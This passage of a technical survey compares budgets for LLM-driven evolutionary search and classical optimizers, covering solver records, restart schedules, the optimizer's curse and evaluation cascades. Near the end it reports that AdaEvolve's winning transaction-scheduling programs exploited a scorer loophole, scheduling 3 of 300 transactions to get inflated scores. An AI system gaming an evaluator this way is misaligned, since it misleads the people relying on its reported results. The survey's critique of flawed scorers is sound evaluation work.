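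The evolution strategy's loss is less certain when the methods are compared by running time. POETS needed about 33 minutes for 4,000 evaluations, and EvoSearch with DeepSeek needed almost nine hours on two GPUs. The evolution strategy took less than half a second per batch, so it could have made at least 64,000 evaluations in 33 minutes. Its score rose by almost 25 points between 2,000 and 4,000 evaluations. It might have levelled off soon afterwards or passed both LLM methods, but the published budgets are too small to tell.

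### Solvers on AlphaEvolve's geometry problems

Several of AlphaEvolve's best-known results are in geometry, where a few formulas can completely describe the task. The Zuse Institute Berlin reported that a team had beaten several of these results with FICO Xpress, a commercial global solver, weeks after Google DeepMind published them. The team also used SCIP, an open-source solver, in two follow-up papers in 2026. *Global Optimization for Combinatorial Geometry Problems Revisited in the Era of LLMs* (Berthold, Kamp and colleagues, January 2026) covered three families of problems from the AlphaEvolve collection. *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems* (Berthold, Kamp and colleagues, May 2026) extended the work to many other shapes.

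These are some of the results on problems where AlphaEvolve had set the record:

| Problem | Goal | AlphaEvolve | Solvers | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 points in a plane, squared ratio of largest to smallest distance | Lower | 12.889266 | 12.889247 | 0.00015% |
| 14 points in space, same ratio | Lower | 4.165850 | 4.165784 | 0.0016% |
| 32 circles in a unit square, sum of radii | Higher | 2.93794 | 2.93957 | 0.055% |
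| 11 hexagons in a hexagon, side of the outer one | Lower | 3.93010 | 3.92451 | 0.14% |
| 12 hexagons in a hexagon, same measure | Lower | 3.94192 | 3.94165 | 0.007% |

Most of these improvements are so small that they might not be real. Solvers normally allow constraints to be violated by about one part in a million, and the improvement for 16 points is only slightly larger than that. The team checked its January solutions with AlphaEvolve's own verification code. For the May paper, it used a tighter tolerance and then adjusted every solution with high-precision arithmetic to remove any overlap.

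The solvers also improved records that had nothing to do with AI. The May paper gives a better way to pack 11 cubes into a larger cube; the previous record dated from 1998. It also gives two new packings of circles in an ellipse, where the last reported progress was in 2007.

### How much computing the solvers used

The January paper says that the hexagon solutions often took minutes with default settings, but it gives no table of times and doesn't name the hardware. FICO says that the circle and distance problems run in "just a few minutes". In the May paper, a typical run had up to 5,000 seconds of local search from random starting points, then up to 10,000 seconds of global search, on one thread of an Intel Xeon Gold 6342 server processor. For their best results, Berthold and colleagues tried five combinations of solver and settings, which makes at most about 21 processor-hours per problem.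 They chose not to report how long the solvers actually took.

Since AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown, these results don't show that the solvers would win with the same budget. But AlphaEvolve makes so many model calls that it probably used at least 21 processor-hours. The solver team also had an advantage over AlphaEvolve on these problems, because it knew which scores to beat and could choose problems that suited its tools. The May paper acknowledges that the kissing number problem, for example, is much harder for a solver because the number of constraints grows so quickly.

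FICO sells Xpress, and two of the five researchers behind both papers work for the company. This is a reason for caution about the papers' claims of speed and ease, but not about the records, which anyone can verify.

One of FICO's claims needs more qualification than its article provides. The article says that "optimization proves optimality", or at least gives a bound, while AlphaEvolve only finds good solutions. For the record packings, the bounds were too loose to prove much. The 32 circles illustrate the difficulty. Their total area can't exceed that of the unit square, so the sum of the squared radii is at most 1/π. A standard inequality then limits the sum of n radii to

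√(n/π)

which is 3.19 for 32 circles. That is 8.6% above the best packing, so a much better one could exist as far as this bound is concerned.

For polygons, the median gap between solution and bound was 10% to 15%, depending on the shapes. The solvers proved optimality only for some packings of five or fewer polygons. With six or more, the bound was generally no better than a simple comparison of areas. On these problems the global solvers were mainly useful as good heuristics. Some of their success may be due to the local search that ran first, which Berthold and colleagues found often helped. They don't report how local search alone would have done with the full time limit, which would have been the natural baseline.

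### Who writes the formulas and the moves

Menet and colleagues point out that their classical methods needed hand-designed moves for each task, while the LLM methods needed only a description. In the circuit task, for example, the classical programs changed whole quantum gates, so they could never produce a syntax error. The team had also exhaustively tuned the rates of these changes, and the evaluation counts exclude that tuning.

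The polygon packings provide the best evidence for this objection. Berthold and colleagues tried five ways of writing the same problem, on 750 combinations of shapes and numbers of shapes. Their preferred version included a rule that the centres of any two polygons must be at least a certain distance apart. The other constraints already imply this rule, but adding it raised the number of cases in which the solvers found a solution from 416 to 734. Another version, which ruled out mirror images and reorderings of the same packing, gave worse solutions in 539 cases. A newcomer who wrote down the obvious formulas could easily have concluded that global solvers don't work on this problem.

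But LLM-driven search needs expertise too. Someone has to write the evaluator, the prompt and the starting program, and the hints in ShinkaEvolve's circle-packing prompt show how much knowledge these can contain. An expert's work on a formulation can also serve many problems. FICO says that going from circles in a square to circles in a rectangle took five changed lines of code. If an expert spends ten hours at $100 an hour on a model, and colleagues use it for 50 problems, the expert's time adds $20 to the cost of each problem.

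A language model can also do some of the expert's work. The January paper calls the use of LLMs to help write optimization models very promising, and OpenEvolve's best packing program ended up calling a standard numerical optimizer. This suggests a baseline that answers much of the objection:

1. Give the model the same task description that the LLM-driven search receives.
2. Ask it for a few complete classical programs, such as an annealing program with suitable moves or a set of formulas for a solver.
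3. Test each program briefly, and charge the model calls and the tests to the budget.
4. Spend everything that remains on processor time for the best one.

If this baseline matches the evolutionary search, the task needed a language model to write the optimizer but not to run the search. If it fails while an expert's version succeeds, the difference measures what the expert contributed.

The objection is strongest for tasks where nobody can define a small change or a useful variable. A classical optimizer can tune the block sizes of a GPU kernel, but it can't switch to a different algorithm unless somebody has included that option among its moves. For such tasks, independent sampling from the same model is a more sensible baseline.

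### Matching processor time with model calls

A classical method uses mostly processor time, and an LLM-driven search may spend most of its money on tokens. The simplest common unit is dollars at rental prices. The cost of either method is

processor-hours × price + GPU-hours × price + tokens × price

with input and output tokens priced separately, and with the evaluator's computing included for both methods.

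When evaluations are cheap, the same amount of money can pay for far more of them with one optimizer than with another. In the hypothetical comparison of budget units, sequential refinement spent $11 on 100 candidates. At an assumed 5 cents per processor-hour, $11 buys 220 hours. If an evaluation takes a millisecond, annealing could make nearly 800 million evaluations in that time. Limiting each method to 100 evaluations would therefore stop annealing very early in its search.

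The adjustment is smaller when evaluations are expensive. Suppose a GPU-hour costs $3, so each 24-hour run in the autoresearch study costs $72. If a code-editing agent makes 300 calls, each reading 15,000 tokens and writing 10,000, at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, the calls add $39 and bring the agent's total to $111. For the same money, a TPE run could last 37 hours instead of 24. The extra hours might not help much, since Ferreira and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement after 300 trials, but an equal-cost comparison should include them.

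Rental prices for processor time vary, and a university with its own cluster may regard that time as free. A paper can address this by reporting a break-even price. Suppose a solver and an LLM-driven search reach the same score, the solver using 21 processor-hours and the LLM search using $20 of model calls and almost no other computing. The solver is then cheaper unless a processor-hour costs more than about 95 cents. Readers can compare that figure with what they pay, after adding any licence fee to the solver's cost.

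Elapsed time depends on how well a method can use many processors. The 220 hours of annealing would take nine days on one processor, but a little over two hours as independent runs on 100 processors. TPE would gain less from 100 processors because it uses the result of each trial to choose the next. A comparison that gives elapsed times should also state the number of processors.

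## Dividing one budget between more runs and longer runs

A budget of 1,000 steps allows one run of 1,000 steps, ten runs of 100 or a hundred runs of ten. A search's *width* is the number of independent runs, and its *depth* is the number of steps in each run. If each step produces one candidate, the total number of candidates is width times depth.

Giving two methods the same total isn't enough for a fair comparison, because a split that suits one method can handicap the other. In this made-up example, both methods have 1,000 steps and keep the best score from all their runs:

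| Split | Expected best, method G | Expected best, method H |
|---|---|---|
| 1 run of 1,000 steps | 70 | 78 |
| 10 runs of 100 steps | 79 | 71 |

G improves quickly and then gets stuck, so fresh starts help it, while H improves slowly and needs long runs. A paper that gives each method one long run will report that H wins by eight points, and a paper that gives each method ten short runs will report that G does. If each method uses whichever split works better for it, G wins by one point.

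Oved and colleagues say that researchers studying LLM-driven evolutionary search usually run each method once, and sometimes up to three times, for a number of steps they choose out of habit. This practice favors methods like H.

### When restarts pay

Whether a restart helps depends on how the chance of success changes during a run. If the chance is the same at every step, as in independent sampling, restarting makes no difference. If it falls because some runs get stuck, restarting helps. If it rises because later steps build on earlier ones, restarting loses that progress. In an evolutionary search, the chance may well rise at first and fall later, so the best time to restart is partway through the run.

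Let X be the number of steps that a single run needs to reach some target. If we restart every L steps until a run succeeds, the expected total is

E[min(X, L)] / P(X ≤ L)

where E[min(X, L)] is the average number of steps per run and P(X ≤ L) is the chance that a run succeeds before the cutoff. This is the average runtime from the section on recording whole runs, with every failed run stopped after L steps.

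Suppose a fifth of all runs reach the target after 10 steps and the rest need 1,000. Without restarts, reaching the target takes 802 steps on average. Restarting every unsuccessful run after 10 steps lowers the average to 50, because each run takes 10 steps and one in five succeeds. With a cutoff of 100 steps, the average is 410. With a cutoff of 9, no run reaches the target.

The best cutoff is easy to find if we know the distribution of X, but we rarely do at the start of a new problem. In *Optimal speedup of Las Vegas algorithms* (1993), Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman gave a schedule of run lengths that works for any distribution. It begins

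1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

Each time the schedule completes a pair of runs of one length, it does a run of twice that length. After these fifteen runs it has spent eight steps on each length: eight runs of one step, four of two, two of four and one of eight. So whatever the right length is, runs of about that length get a fair share of the budget. The number of different lengths grows only with the logarithm of the total budget, which limits the loss from dividing it among them.

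Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) state in *From Language Models to Control Policies* that if the best fixed cutoff needs ℓ steps on average, Luby's schedule needs at most on the order of ℓ × log ℓ. They also state that, in the worst case, no other schedule that works without knowing the distribution can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

A logarithmic factor can still be expensive when each step is a paid model call. In our example, a run needs at least 10 steps to succeed. The first run that long in Luby's schedule has 16 steps and starts after shorter runs have used 64 steps, while the best fixed cutoff needs 50 steps on average. Users can reduce this waste by multiplying every length by a unit. With a unit of 5, the schedule is 5, 5, 10, 5, 5, 10, 20 and so on, so the third run is long enough.

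The guarantee applies to the time until success. On a task with an open-ended score, someone has to define success as reaching a target score, and the best cutoff for an easy target may be a poor choice for a hard one.

### Forty runs of two hundred steps

Oved and colleagues measured how the best split varies between methods. They ran each of three search strategies (OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve) 40 times on each of five tasks, with 200 steps per run. All runs used GPT-5-mini, and each task had the same evaluator for all three strategies. That is 8,000 candidates for each combination of strategy and task, or 120,000 in total.

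Three of the tasks come from computer systems. PRISM is about scheduling work on machines that serve language models, Cloudcast is about broadcasting data cheaply, and transaction scheduling is about ordering database operations so they finish early. The other two are the Heilbronn problem and circle packing.

The researchers didn't need new runs for each split. To estimate the score for four runs of 50 steps, for example, they cut all 40 logged runs after 50 steps and computed the expected best of four with the subset estimator. These were the best splits for the three systems tasks at about a tenth of the full budget, or roughly 800 candidates:

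| Task | EvoX | OpenEvolve | AdaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 4 runs of 196 steps | 36 runs of 22 | 7 runs of 115 |
| Cloudcast | 6 runs of 134 | 5 runs of 162 | 7 runs of 114 |
| Transaction scheduling | 4 runs of 198 | 13 runs of 60 | 19 runs of 40 |

On PRISM, EvoX did best with a few long runs and OpenEvolve with many short ones. On Cloudcast, the best splits for the three strategies were fairly similar.

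In the PRISM example, the choice of split could have made little difference to OpenEvolve's score. A single OpenEvolve run of 200 steps scored 26.240 on average, and the best of all forty scored 26.256. Switching OpenEvolve from 36 short runs to EvoX's four long ones could therefore have lowered its score by about 0.016 points at most, or 0.06%. EvoX's score might have fallen more with OpenEvolve's split, since runs of 22 steps may be too short for it.

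### Rankings at one run and at forty

The study also ranks the strategies by their expected best score after one full-length run and after forty. Higher is better throughout, with Cloudcast scores in thousandths and Heilbronn scores in hundredths:

| Task | Runs | EvoX | OpenEvolve | AdaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudcast | 1 | 1.19 | 1.33 | 1.50 |
| Cloudcast | 40 | 1.82 | 1.52 | 1.59 |
| PRISM | 1 | 26.254 | 26.240 | 26.285 |
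| PRISM | 40 | 26.256 | 26.256 | 26.788 |
| Heilbronn | 1 | 2.955 | 2.931 | 3.039 |
| Heilbronn | 40 | 3.523 | 3.388 | 3.498 |
| Transaction scheduling | 1 | 4,255 | 4,229 | 4,766 |
| Transaction scheduling | 40 | 4,386 | 4,973 | 21,277 |

On Cloudcast, EvoX ranks last when each strategy gets one run and first when each gets forty. A researcher who ran each strategy only once would probably have dropped EvoX, which produced the best program in the whole experiment.

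This reversal is less certain than it looks in the table, because each forty-run figure is the best result from just one set of forty runs. If an EvoX run as good as the best one turns up once in forty runs on average, a new set of forty would contain no such run 36% of the time. EvoX's 14% lead over AdaEvolve is large, but it might depend on one lucky run. On Heilbronn, where EvoX also overtakes AdaEvolve, the lead is only 0.7%.

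The comparison also raises the total budget from 200 candidates to 8,000. EvoX gained more than its rivals from additional runs on Cloudcast, which is a reason to expect that more runs suit it better there than longer ones. The comparison doesn't show which of the three strategies performs best when all have the same total budget and each uses its own best split.

The transaction-scheduling ranking is unusable because the evaluator accepted schedules that omitted transactions. Two of AdaEvolve's forty runs scheduled only one transaction per workload. If both scored about 21,000, the other 38 averaged roughly 3,900, below both rivals. In that case, the two runs would explain AdaEvolve's lead whether the comparison uses one run or forty.

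The same flaw affects the advice on depth. Oved and colleagues say that AdaEvolve's score on this task peaks at 40 steps and that further depth is wasted. But the best score in the log comes from one of those invalid schedules, so the peak shows how soon AdaEvolve found the loophole and is weak evidence of how long a useful run should be. Their PRISM example, in which EvoX had reached its top score by step 60, supports the advice better.

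One test of how large a budget gives a reliable ranking used 2,000 artificial sets of runs drawn from the log. It measured how often a smaller budget ranked the strategies differently from the full budget. Adding runs steadily reduced the disagreement, while adding steps reduced it only when runs were already long. The disagreement is zero at the full budget by construction, so the test can't show that the full-budget ranking is correct. That ranking also depends on single maxima.

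The protocol is good because it shows the score for every split, without new runs, from a log that many researchers could already have. It is unclear how much a poor split worsens the score on these tasks, because the published tables give the best splits but not the scores of the alternatives.

### Runs that end far apart

A team can learn more about restarts by pooling logs from many experiments. *ROAR* (Lin, Ramani and colleagues, 2026) collected 928 runs from several open-source search systems. All but 14 were on the three problems that Ellis and Castro had studied. Ellis and Castro also worked on *ROAR*, so the two sets of runs probably overlap.

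Lin and colleagues first examined the final scores of runs with identical settings. They had at least ten runs for each of 24 configurations (combinations of problem, model and search procedure). They classified the scores as two-peaked in 12 of the 24.

This description fits the knapsack problem well. Runs scored either close to zero or at least 99 out of 100, with few in between. If half of all runs fail, splitting the budget between two runs reduces the chance that no run succeeds from a half to a quarter, provided the shorter runs are still long enough to succeed.

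The evidence for two peaks is weaker on polyomino packing. The classification relies on a formula that combines the skewness and kurtosis of the scores, and a very lopsided distribution with a single peak can also pass its threshold. Lin and colleagues describe the polyomino scores as spread continuously from 0 to about 82. Whatever the shape of the distribution, runs with the same settings ended with very different scores, which makes additional runs worthwhile.

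Lin and colleagues also measured how often a stalled run recovers. When a run had gone k steps without improving, they checked whether it improved in the next k/3 steps (the next ten, for a run that had stalled for 30). Typically fewer than 15% recovered, and after longer stalls the figure fell to about 4%. They compare this with a ceiling of 63%, derived from a statistical rule of thumb for independent trials, and conclude that continuing a stalled run wastes most of the additional steps.

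The 63% is a misleading baseline because it comes from the highest chance of improvement compatible with the stall. A better baseline is independent sampling, in which the n-th try sets a record with probability 1/n. If such a search found its best score at step 15 and has not improved in the 15 steps since, its chance of a new record in the next five steps is 5/35, or 14%. The polyomino runs recovered in 13% to 14% of cases.

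Restarting a stalled search helps only if a fresh run would do better with the remaining steps than the stalled one. A low recovery rate alone isn't a reason to restart. In independent sampling, for example, stalled searches seldom recover, yet restarting doesn't help.

### A restart rule from old logs

Lin and colleagues tested this directly, at least in simulation. Their rule abandons a run when it exceeds a limit on steps without improvement (the patience limit) or reaches a maximum length. It then starts a new run with the remaining budget, and reports the best score from any run. They chose both limits separately for each configuration and compared the rule with a single uninterrupted run, using a budget of 50 steps for each.

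| Problem | Configurations | Runs | Average gain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyomino packing | 9 | 115 | 18.9 | 11.6 to 25.6 |
| Knapsack | 3 | 37 | 16.9 | −1.0 to 33.6 |

Scores run from 0 to 100, so gaining 18.9 points without a larger budget is a big improvement. The knapsack gain is similar in size, but it comes from only three configurations and could be due to chance. The rule helped in 11 of the 12 configurations. The best patience limit ranged from 2 to 22 steps and varied even between configurations on the same problem, so a limit from this study can't be assumed to suit another system.

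Lin and colleagues tested the rule using logged runs, without new searches. They cut a logged run where the rule would have stopped it and filled the remaining steps with other logged runs of the same configuration, drawn at random. They chose the settings using the same runs that served as replacements, and they say the gain is probably overstated. When they used half the runs to choose the settings and the other half as replacements, the gain was smaller, though still positive in 10 of the 12 configurations.

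The test also left out five configurations whose runs all scored nearly the same, where no rule could have changed much. The average therefore applies only to configurations whose scores vary widely between runs, and a user has to identify those first. The test compared the rule only with a single run of 50 steps. Five runs of ten steps, with no patience limit, might have produced much of the same gain.

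### Medium-length runs in a steel mill

Siboni and colleagues compared fixed splits of the budget on a different kind of task, hot steel rolling. In this process, a mill presses a slab thinner over several passes. A language model wrote programs to control the mill, and a simulator scored them. The team made 52 runs, 49 of them with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and each run lasted between 1 and 30 steps. Half of the runs found their best program by step 4.

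Medium-length runs did best in the logs. With a total of 20 steps, two runs of ten had an expected best reward of 40.8, and one run of 20 had 40.6. Four runs of five were about 1.6 points behind the two runs of ten, a gap that could be noise. With a total of 40 steps, forty one-step runs had an expected best reward of 36.4, compared with 45.4 for the best split. With totals of 30 steps or more, runs of 30 steps trailed the best split by 0.8 to 2.4 points.

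How the budget is split between more runs and longer runs seems to matter little when runs last between 10 and 20 steps, but a great deal when they are too short for the model to use any feedback. A method that needs ten steps of feedback would look ineffective if a comparison gave it forty runs of one step each.

In these logs, 35 of the 52 runs ended before their planned length, and most of those were doing poorly, so the surviving runs make long runs look better than they are. Siboni and colleagues reached similar conclusions when they repeated the analysis on only the 17 runs that reached their planned length, but the margins of error are wide with so few runs.

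They also used the logs to simulate Luby's schedule. For several target rewards, these are the average numbers of steps needed to reach the target:

| Target | Best cutoff | Restart at the best cutoff | Restart every 30 steps | Luby, unit 1 | Luby, unit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12 | 6.2 | 9.0 | 8.4 | 7.7 |
| 35 | 17 | 12.4 | 19.2 | 15.8 | 14.2 |
| 40 | 21 | 20.2 | 33.7 | 45.1 | 36.2 |
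| 45 | 24 | 40.5 | 61.0 | 101.2 | 68.9 |
| 50 | 19 | 76.0 | 140.0 | 214.1 | 110.8 |

With a unit of 5, Luby's schedule needed 1.1 to 1.8 times as many steps as the best cutoff, which the user could only have known in hindsight. With a unit of 1, it needed up to 2.8 times as many, because so much of the budget went to one-step runs. The user therefore still has to guess a unit when using Luby's schedule, though not a cutoff. Restarting every 30 steps was slightly faster than the unit-5 schedule for two of the five targets.

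Unlike Lin and colleagues, this team also tested the schedule in an actual search. That search, with 15 runs and 160 steps, reached a reward of 51.6, close to the simulated average of 50.9. The 52 original runs had reached 55.5, but with 730 steps.

In a second search with the same schedule, later runs could see the three best programs from earlier ones. The median score rose from 34.4 to 43.2, but the best score fell from 51.6 to 48.3. Sharing programs may have made the runs more alike, raising the typical score but reducing the variation that makes extra runs useful. With only one search of each kind, the difference could also be luck.

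### Coding agents do better without restarts

Restarts can also lower performance. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 147,002 logged attempts by AI agents to fix issues in software projects, where each attempt either passes the project's tests or fails. The paper applied rules to these logs that abandon an attempt early and use the remaining tokens for a fresh one. In 216 of the 224 combinations of settings it tried, continuing the original attempt solved more issues at a lower average cost.

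If an agent with a budget of 75,000 tokens stops an attempt after 20,000, the next attempt has only 55,000 left and must use some of them to reread the same files. The early part of an attempt also gave almost no warning of failure. A trained predictor that saw the first 20,000 tokens of a successful and a failed attempt at the same issue did no better than chance at telling them apart.

Both kinds of restart solved fewer issues than continuing, but restarting based on the predictor solved up to 1.98 percentage points more than restarting the same share of attempts at random. Nearly all of that gain came from interrupting fewer attempts on easy issues. A developer who compared the predictor only with random restarts would have reported a success. Tests of a restart rule should therefore always include an uninterrupted run of the same total length, as in ROAR.

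These results don't apply directly to tasks with open-ended scores. A search for better packings keeps the best score from every run it abandons, whereas an abandoned coding attempt contributes nothing to the final result. Restarting therefore loses less in a packing search, especially if a new run can make progress within a few steps.

A compromise is to restart but keep some of the work. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Srinivasan et al., 2026), an agent starting a new attempt can see the code edits from the abandoned one but not its conversation, so that it doesn't follow the same faulty reasoning. This raised one model's success rate from 66.6% to 71.8%, while restarting from nothing reached 66.8%. The new attempts had a fresh budget, however, so the comparison with a single attempt isn't at the same budget. The best-of-k formulas also don't apply to runs that inherit code from one another.

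### Deciding during the search

A patience limit is a crude way to decide when to stop, because even a productive run can have a long unlucky stretch. *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (2026) instead proposes a statistical test that compares successive versions of a system and accumulates evidence that further improvement is no longer worthwhile. The test also starts a fresh count every round, so that large early gains can't hide a later stall.

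The user sets a false-alarm level δ. If improvement remains worthwhile and the test's assumptions hold, the average time before a false alarm is at least 1/δ rounds, or 100 rounds when δ is 0.01. This limits how often the test stops a good run too early, but it doesn't show whether a fresh run would do better.

Other systems change the balance between exploring and refining as the budget runs down. The research agent in *PRIMESCIENTIST* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) chooses between branches of a tree of plans with probability proportional to each branch's average score raised to a power. That power is the total budget divided by the remaining budget, capped at 10. If one branch averages 0.8 and another 0.4, the agent is twice as likely to pick the first at the start, four times as likely when half the budget is left, and 1,024 times as likely when a tenth is left.

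A system that plans its own split between more runs and longer runs has no fixed width and depth to report. Its behavior depends on the total budget, so researchers have to run it separately at each budget they compare. Yu and colleagues count the tokens used for planning toward the same budget as the tokens used to carry out the plans, as a fair comparison requires.

### Choosing a split for each method

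Oved and colleagues say that predicting the best split without first exploring the grid is still an open question. In the meantime, a team can estimate it from a modest number of trial runs:

1. **Pilot runs.** Make perhaps ten runs of each method, as long as the longest run under consideration, and log every step. Give every method the same pilot budget.
2. **Replay.** Cut the logged runs at different depths and estimate the expected best score for each split that fits the final budget. Replay any restart rule in the same way. The number of runs in a split should stay well below the number in the log.
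3. **Choice.** Pick one split or restart rule for each method and write it down. If several are within noise of one another, runs of medium length are a reasonable choice.
4. **Test.** Make new runs with the chosen splits and report their scores. The pilot scores don't count, because the best of many splits on one log will look better than it is.
5. **Accounting.** Report the cost of the pilot runs and add it to the budget.

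The pilot runs are best done on other tasks of the same kind. Researchers do something similar for classical restarts. *Restart Schedules for Ensembles of Problem Instances* presents ways to compute one schedule for a whole set of problems, and bounds on how much worse a schedule learned from training problems can do on new ones. Those bounds help only if the new problems resemble the training problems, and the wide range of patience limits in ROAR suggests that they may not.

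The pilot can easily use more steps than the final test. Suppose the final budget is 800 steps per method, and the pilot takes ten runs of 200 steps, or 2,000 in total. If the pilot uses the same task as the final test, each method has used 2,800 steps, and a rival that needs no pilot should get 2,800 as well. If the pilot uses another task and the team then applies the split to 20 new tasks, the pilot adds only 100 steps per new task.

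Papers don't always count preliminary tests in the budget they state. In *MuEvo* (2026), which evolves the components of optimization programs, every method first gets 25 evaluations per component for preliminary tests. The main search then gets 100 evaluations, not counting the preliminary ones. Since all the methods in the paper get the same preliminary allowance, it doesn't favor any of them. But another team that gave its own system only 100 evaluations in total would be giving it too few for a fair comparison with the paper's scores. One variant in the paper searches for three components separately and uses 300 evaluations in the main search, so it doesn't have the same budget as the other methods.

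A team that can't run a pilot can still try two splits of the same total, such as one run of 800 steps and eight runs of 100. If the same method wins both times, its lead probably doesn't depend on the split. If the winner changes, the team should report both results.

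## Telling a better method from noise and from flaws in the scorer

Even when two methods have equal budgets, each split in the way that suits it, the method with the higher score may not be better. Its winning program may have been lucky in its evaluation, or it may exploit a mistake in the evaluator. Both become more likely as the budget grows, because a longer search produces more candidates.

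### The optimizer's curse

A packing gets the same score every time we check it, but many other tasks have noisy evaluators. A program's speed varies from one timing to the next, and a language model may answer a question correctly on one try and wrongly on another.

Suppose the evaluator is right on average for every candidate. The highest measured score will still be too high on average, because the winner is partly the candidate with the luckiest evaluation. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave the effect its name. For example, suppose every candidate has a true accuracy of 70%, and the evaluator's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 points:

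| Candidates tried | Average top score | True accuracy of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 70 |
| 3 | 72.5 | 70 |
| 10 | 74.6 | 70 |
| 100 | 77.5 | 70 |
| 1,000 | 79.7 | 70 |

As a system tries more candidates, its top score rises just as the expected best would if the scores were accurate, even though all the programs here are equally good. A system that tries 1,000 candidates would beat one that tries ten by about five points.

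*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that also holds when the candidates' true scores differ. The winner's measured score is at least as high as the truly best candidate's, and its true score is no higher. The winner's error (measured score minus true score) is therefore at least as large as the truly best candidate's error, which is zero on average.

The top score is inflated less when candidates really differ. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their figure for three candidates whose true values are one standard deviation of the noise apart. The top score is then too high by 0.54 standard deviations on average, not 0.22 as the original article reported. For three equal candidates, it is too high by 0.85.

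One remedy is to shrink each score towards the average. If true quality has standard deviation s among the candidates and the noise has standard deviation e, and both are normal, the best estimate of a candidate's true score is

average + s² / (s² + e²) × (measured score − average)

If the true values have a standard deviation of s = 2 and the noise has a standard deviation of e = 3, a candidate that scores 76 when the average is 70 probably has a true value of about 71.8. Ben-Haim points out that the distribution of true values is hard to know. A team can estimate s² by subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the measured scores, but the estimate is poor with few candidates.

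### An experiment with agent designs

Gideoni and colleagues found what looks like a strong optimizer's curse when they compared methods for designing *scaffolds*, which are programs that answer a question by making several calls to a language model and combining the replies. The scaffolds used a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, to answer questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 questions per contest in this data set.

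ShinkaEvolve tested about 60 scaffolds, independent sampling tested 50, and ADAS, an older system for designing agents, ran up to 90 evaluations. Each scaffold answered the 2024 questions three times, and each search kept the most accurate one. The winners then answered the 2025 questions. Two handwritten scaffolds, which ask the model five or ten times and take the most common answer, served as a comparison.

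The winners from all three search methods lost more than ten points between the 2024 and 2025 questions, while the majority votes lost about five. The 2025 questions were probably harder, which would explain a loss of five points for everyone. We would expect the additional loss from the optimizer's curse, because the winners were picked from dozens of candidates and the majority votes were not. On the 2025 questions, both majority votes beat all three search methods.

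A rough calculation supports this explanation. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that the standard deviation would fall to 0.5 points if each question were asked about 60 times. With three repetitions it would be about 2.2 points, so the best of 50 equally good scaffolds would score about five points too high.

In the original scores, independent sampling seemed to be the best of the three search methods. After ten evaluations of each winning scaffold, its results were no longer distinguishable from ShinkaEvolve's. The *probability of improvement*, the chance that one evaluation of ShinkaEvolve's scaffold beats one evaluation of independent sampling's scaffold, was 0.49, where 0.5 means neither has an advantage.

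That result appears to compare one scaffold from each method, so it is good evidence that those two scaffolds are about equally accurate but weaker evidence about the search methods. The methods also used different language models to write the scaffolds, Gemini 2.5 Pro for independent sampling and three models for ShinkaEvolve.

The probability of improvement can also disagree with the average. In an example from the same paper, one scaffold always scores 20%, while another scores 12% nine times out of ten and 100% otherwise. The second has the higher average, 20.8%, but loses nine comparisons out of ten. Gideoni and colleagues prefer the first, but a user who cares about the total number of correct answers over many uses should prefer the second.

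### Re-evaluating the finalists

Evaluating every candidate many times reduces the noise but is expensive. Gideoni and colleagues recommend an *evaluation cascade*, which gives every candidate a cheap evaluation and repeats it more thoroughly for the most promising ones. If one pass through the 30 questions costs $1, these are the costs for 50 scaffolds:

| Plan | Cost |
|---|---|
| 3 passes for every scaffold | $150 |
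| 10 passes for every scaffold | $500 |
| 3 passes for every scaffold, then 10 for the best ten | $250 |
| 60 passes for every scaffold | $3,000 |
| 3 passes for every scaffold, then 60 for the best ten | $750 |

The cascade halves the cost at ten passes, in line with the paper's estimate for re-evaluating the top 20%. But an excellent scaffold with an unlucky first evaluation may never reach the second stage.

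The final choice should use only the second-stage scores, since the finalists' first-stage scores are inflated. Choosing the best of ten finalists inflates the winner's score again, though by less. With ten passes the noise is about 1.2 points, so that score could still be almost two points too high. The published score should come from another fresh evaluation of the winner alone. The budget should include all these evaluations.

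Repeating the same 30 questions also can't show whether a scaffold happens to suit them, so the final evaluation needs new questions. For final results, Gideoni and colleagues recommend at least 300 question evaluations, which can include repetitions, and a 95% confidence interval.

With a cascade, independent sampling found a scaffold that beat every scaffold found without a cascade. That scaffold did about as well as asking the model ten times and taking the most common answer.

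Re-evaluation is more certain to give an accurate score than to lead to a better program. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studied language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a new version if it scored better on a fixed set of questions. The final score was higher than accuracy on questions the loop had never used, by 13 to 20 points when the fixed set had 16 questions and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

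They also tried choosing the best version on half of the questions and accepting it only if it also won on the other half. Over whole runs, this didn't beat the simple rule, probably because each decision used only half the data, whereas a cascade runs additional evaluations. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, but a single estimate was still typically off by about six points.

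A team can also check whether a gain is larger than luck alone would produce. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) describes a run of the optimizer GEPA that tested three candidates on 100 mathematics questions. If none of them had been a real improvement, the best would typically have appeared to gain 1.9 points, and more than 4.9 only one time in twenty. The best candidate actually gained 6.0 points, and it also did better on new questions. In another of the paper's experiments, an optimizer accepted an edit that raised the score by 0.8 points during selection but lowered it by 6.2 points on the test.

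### One transaction in a hundred

Repeating an evaluation doesn't help if the evaluator has a flaw, because a program that exploits the flaw gets the same high score every time. The incomplete schedules in the forty-run study by Oved and colleagues are an example. A program has to order 100 database transactions in each of three workloads so that they finish as early as possible. The score is a million divided by one plus the finishing time.

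The evaluator checked that the transactions in a schedule were in a valid order, but not that all 100 were there. These were the best programs from forty runs of each strategy:

| Strategy | Score | Finishing time | Transactions scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 21,277 | 46 | 3 of 300 |
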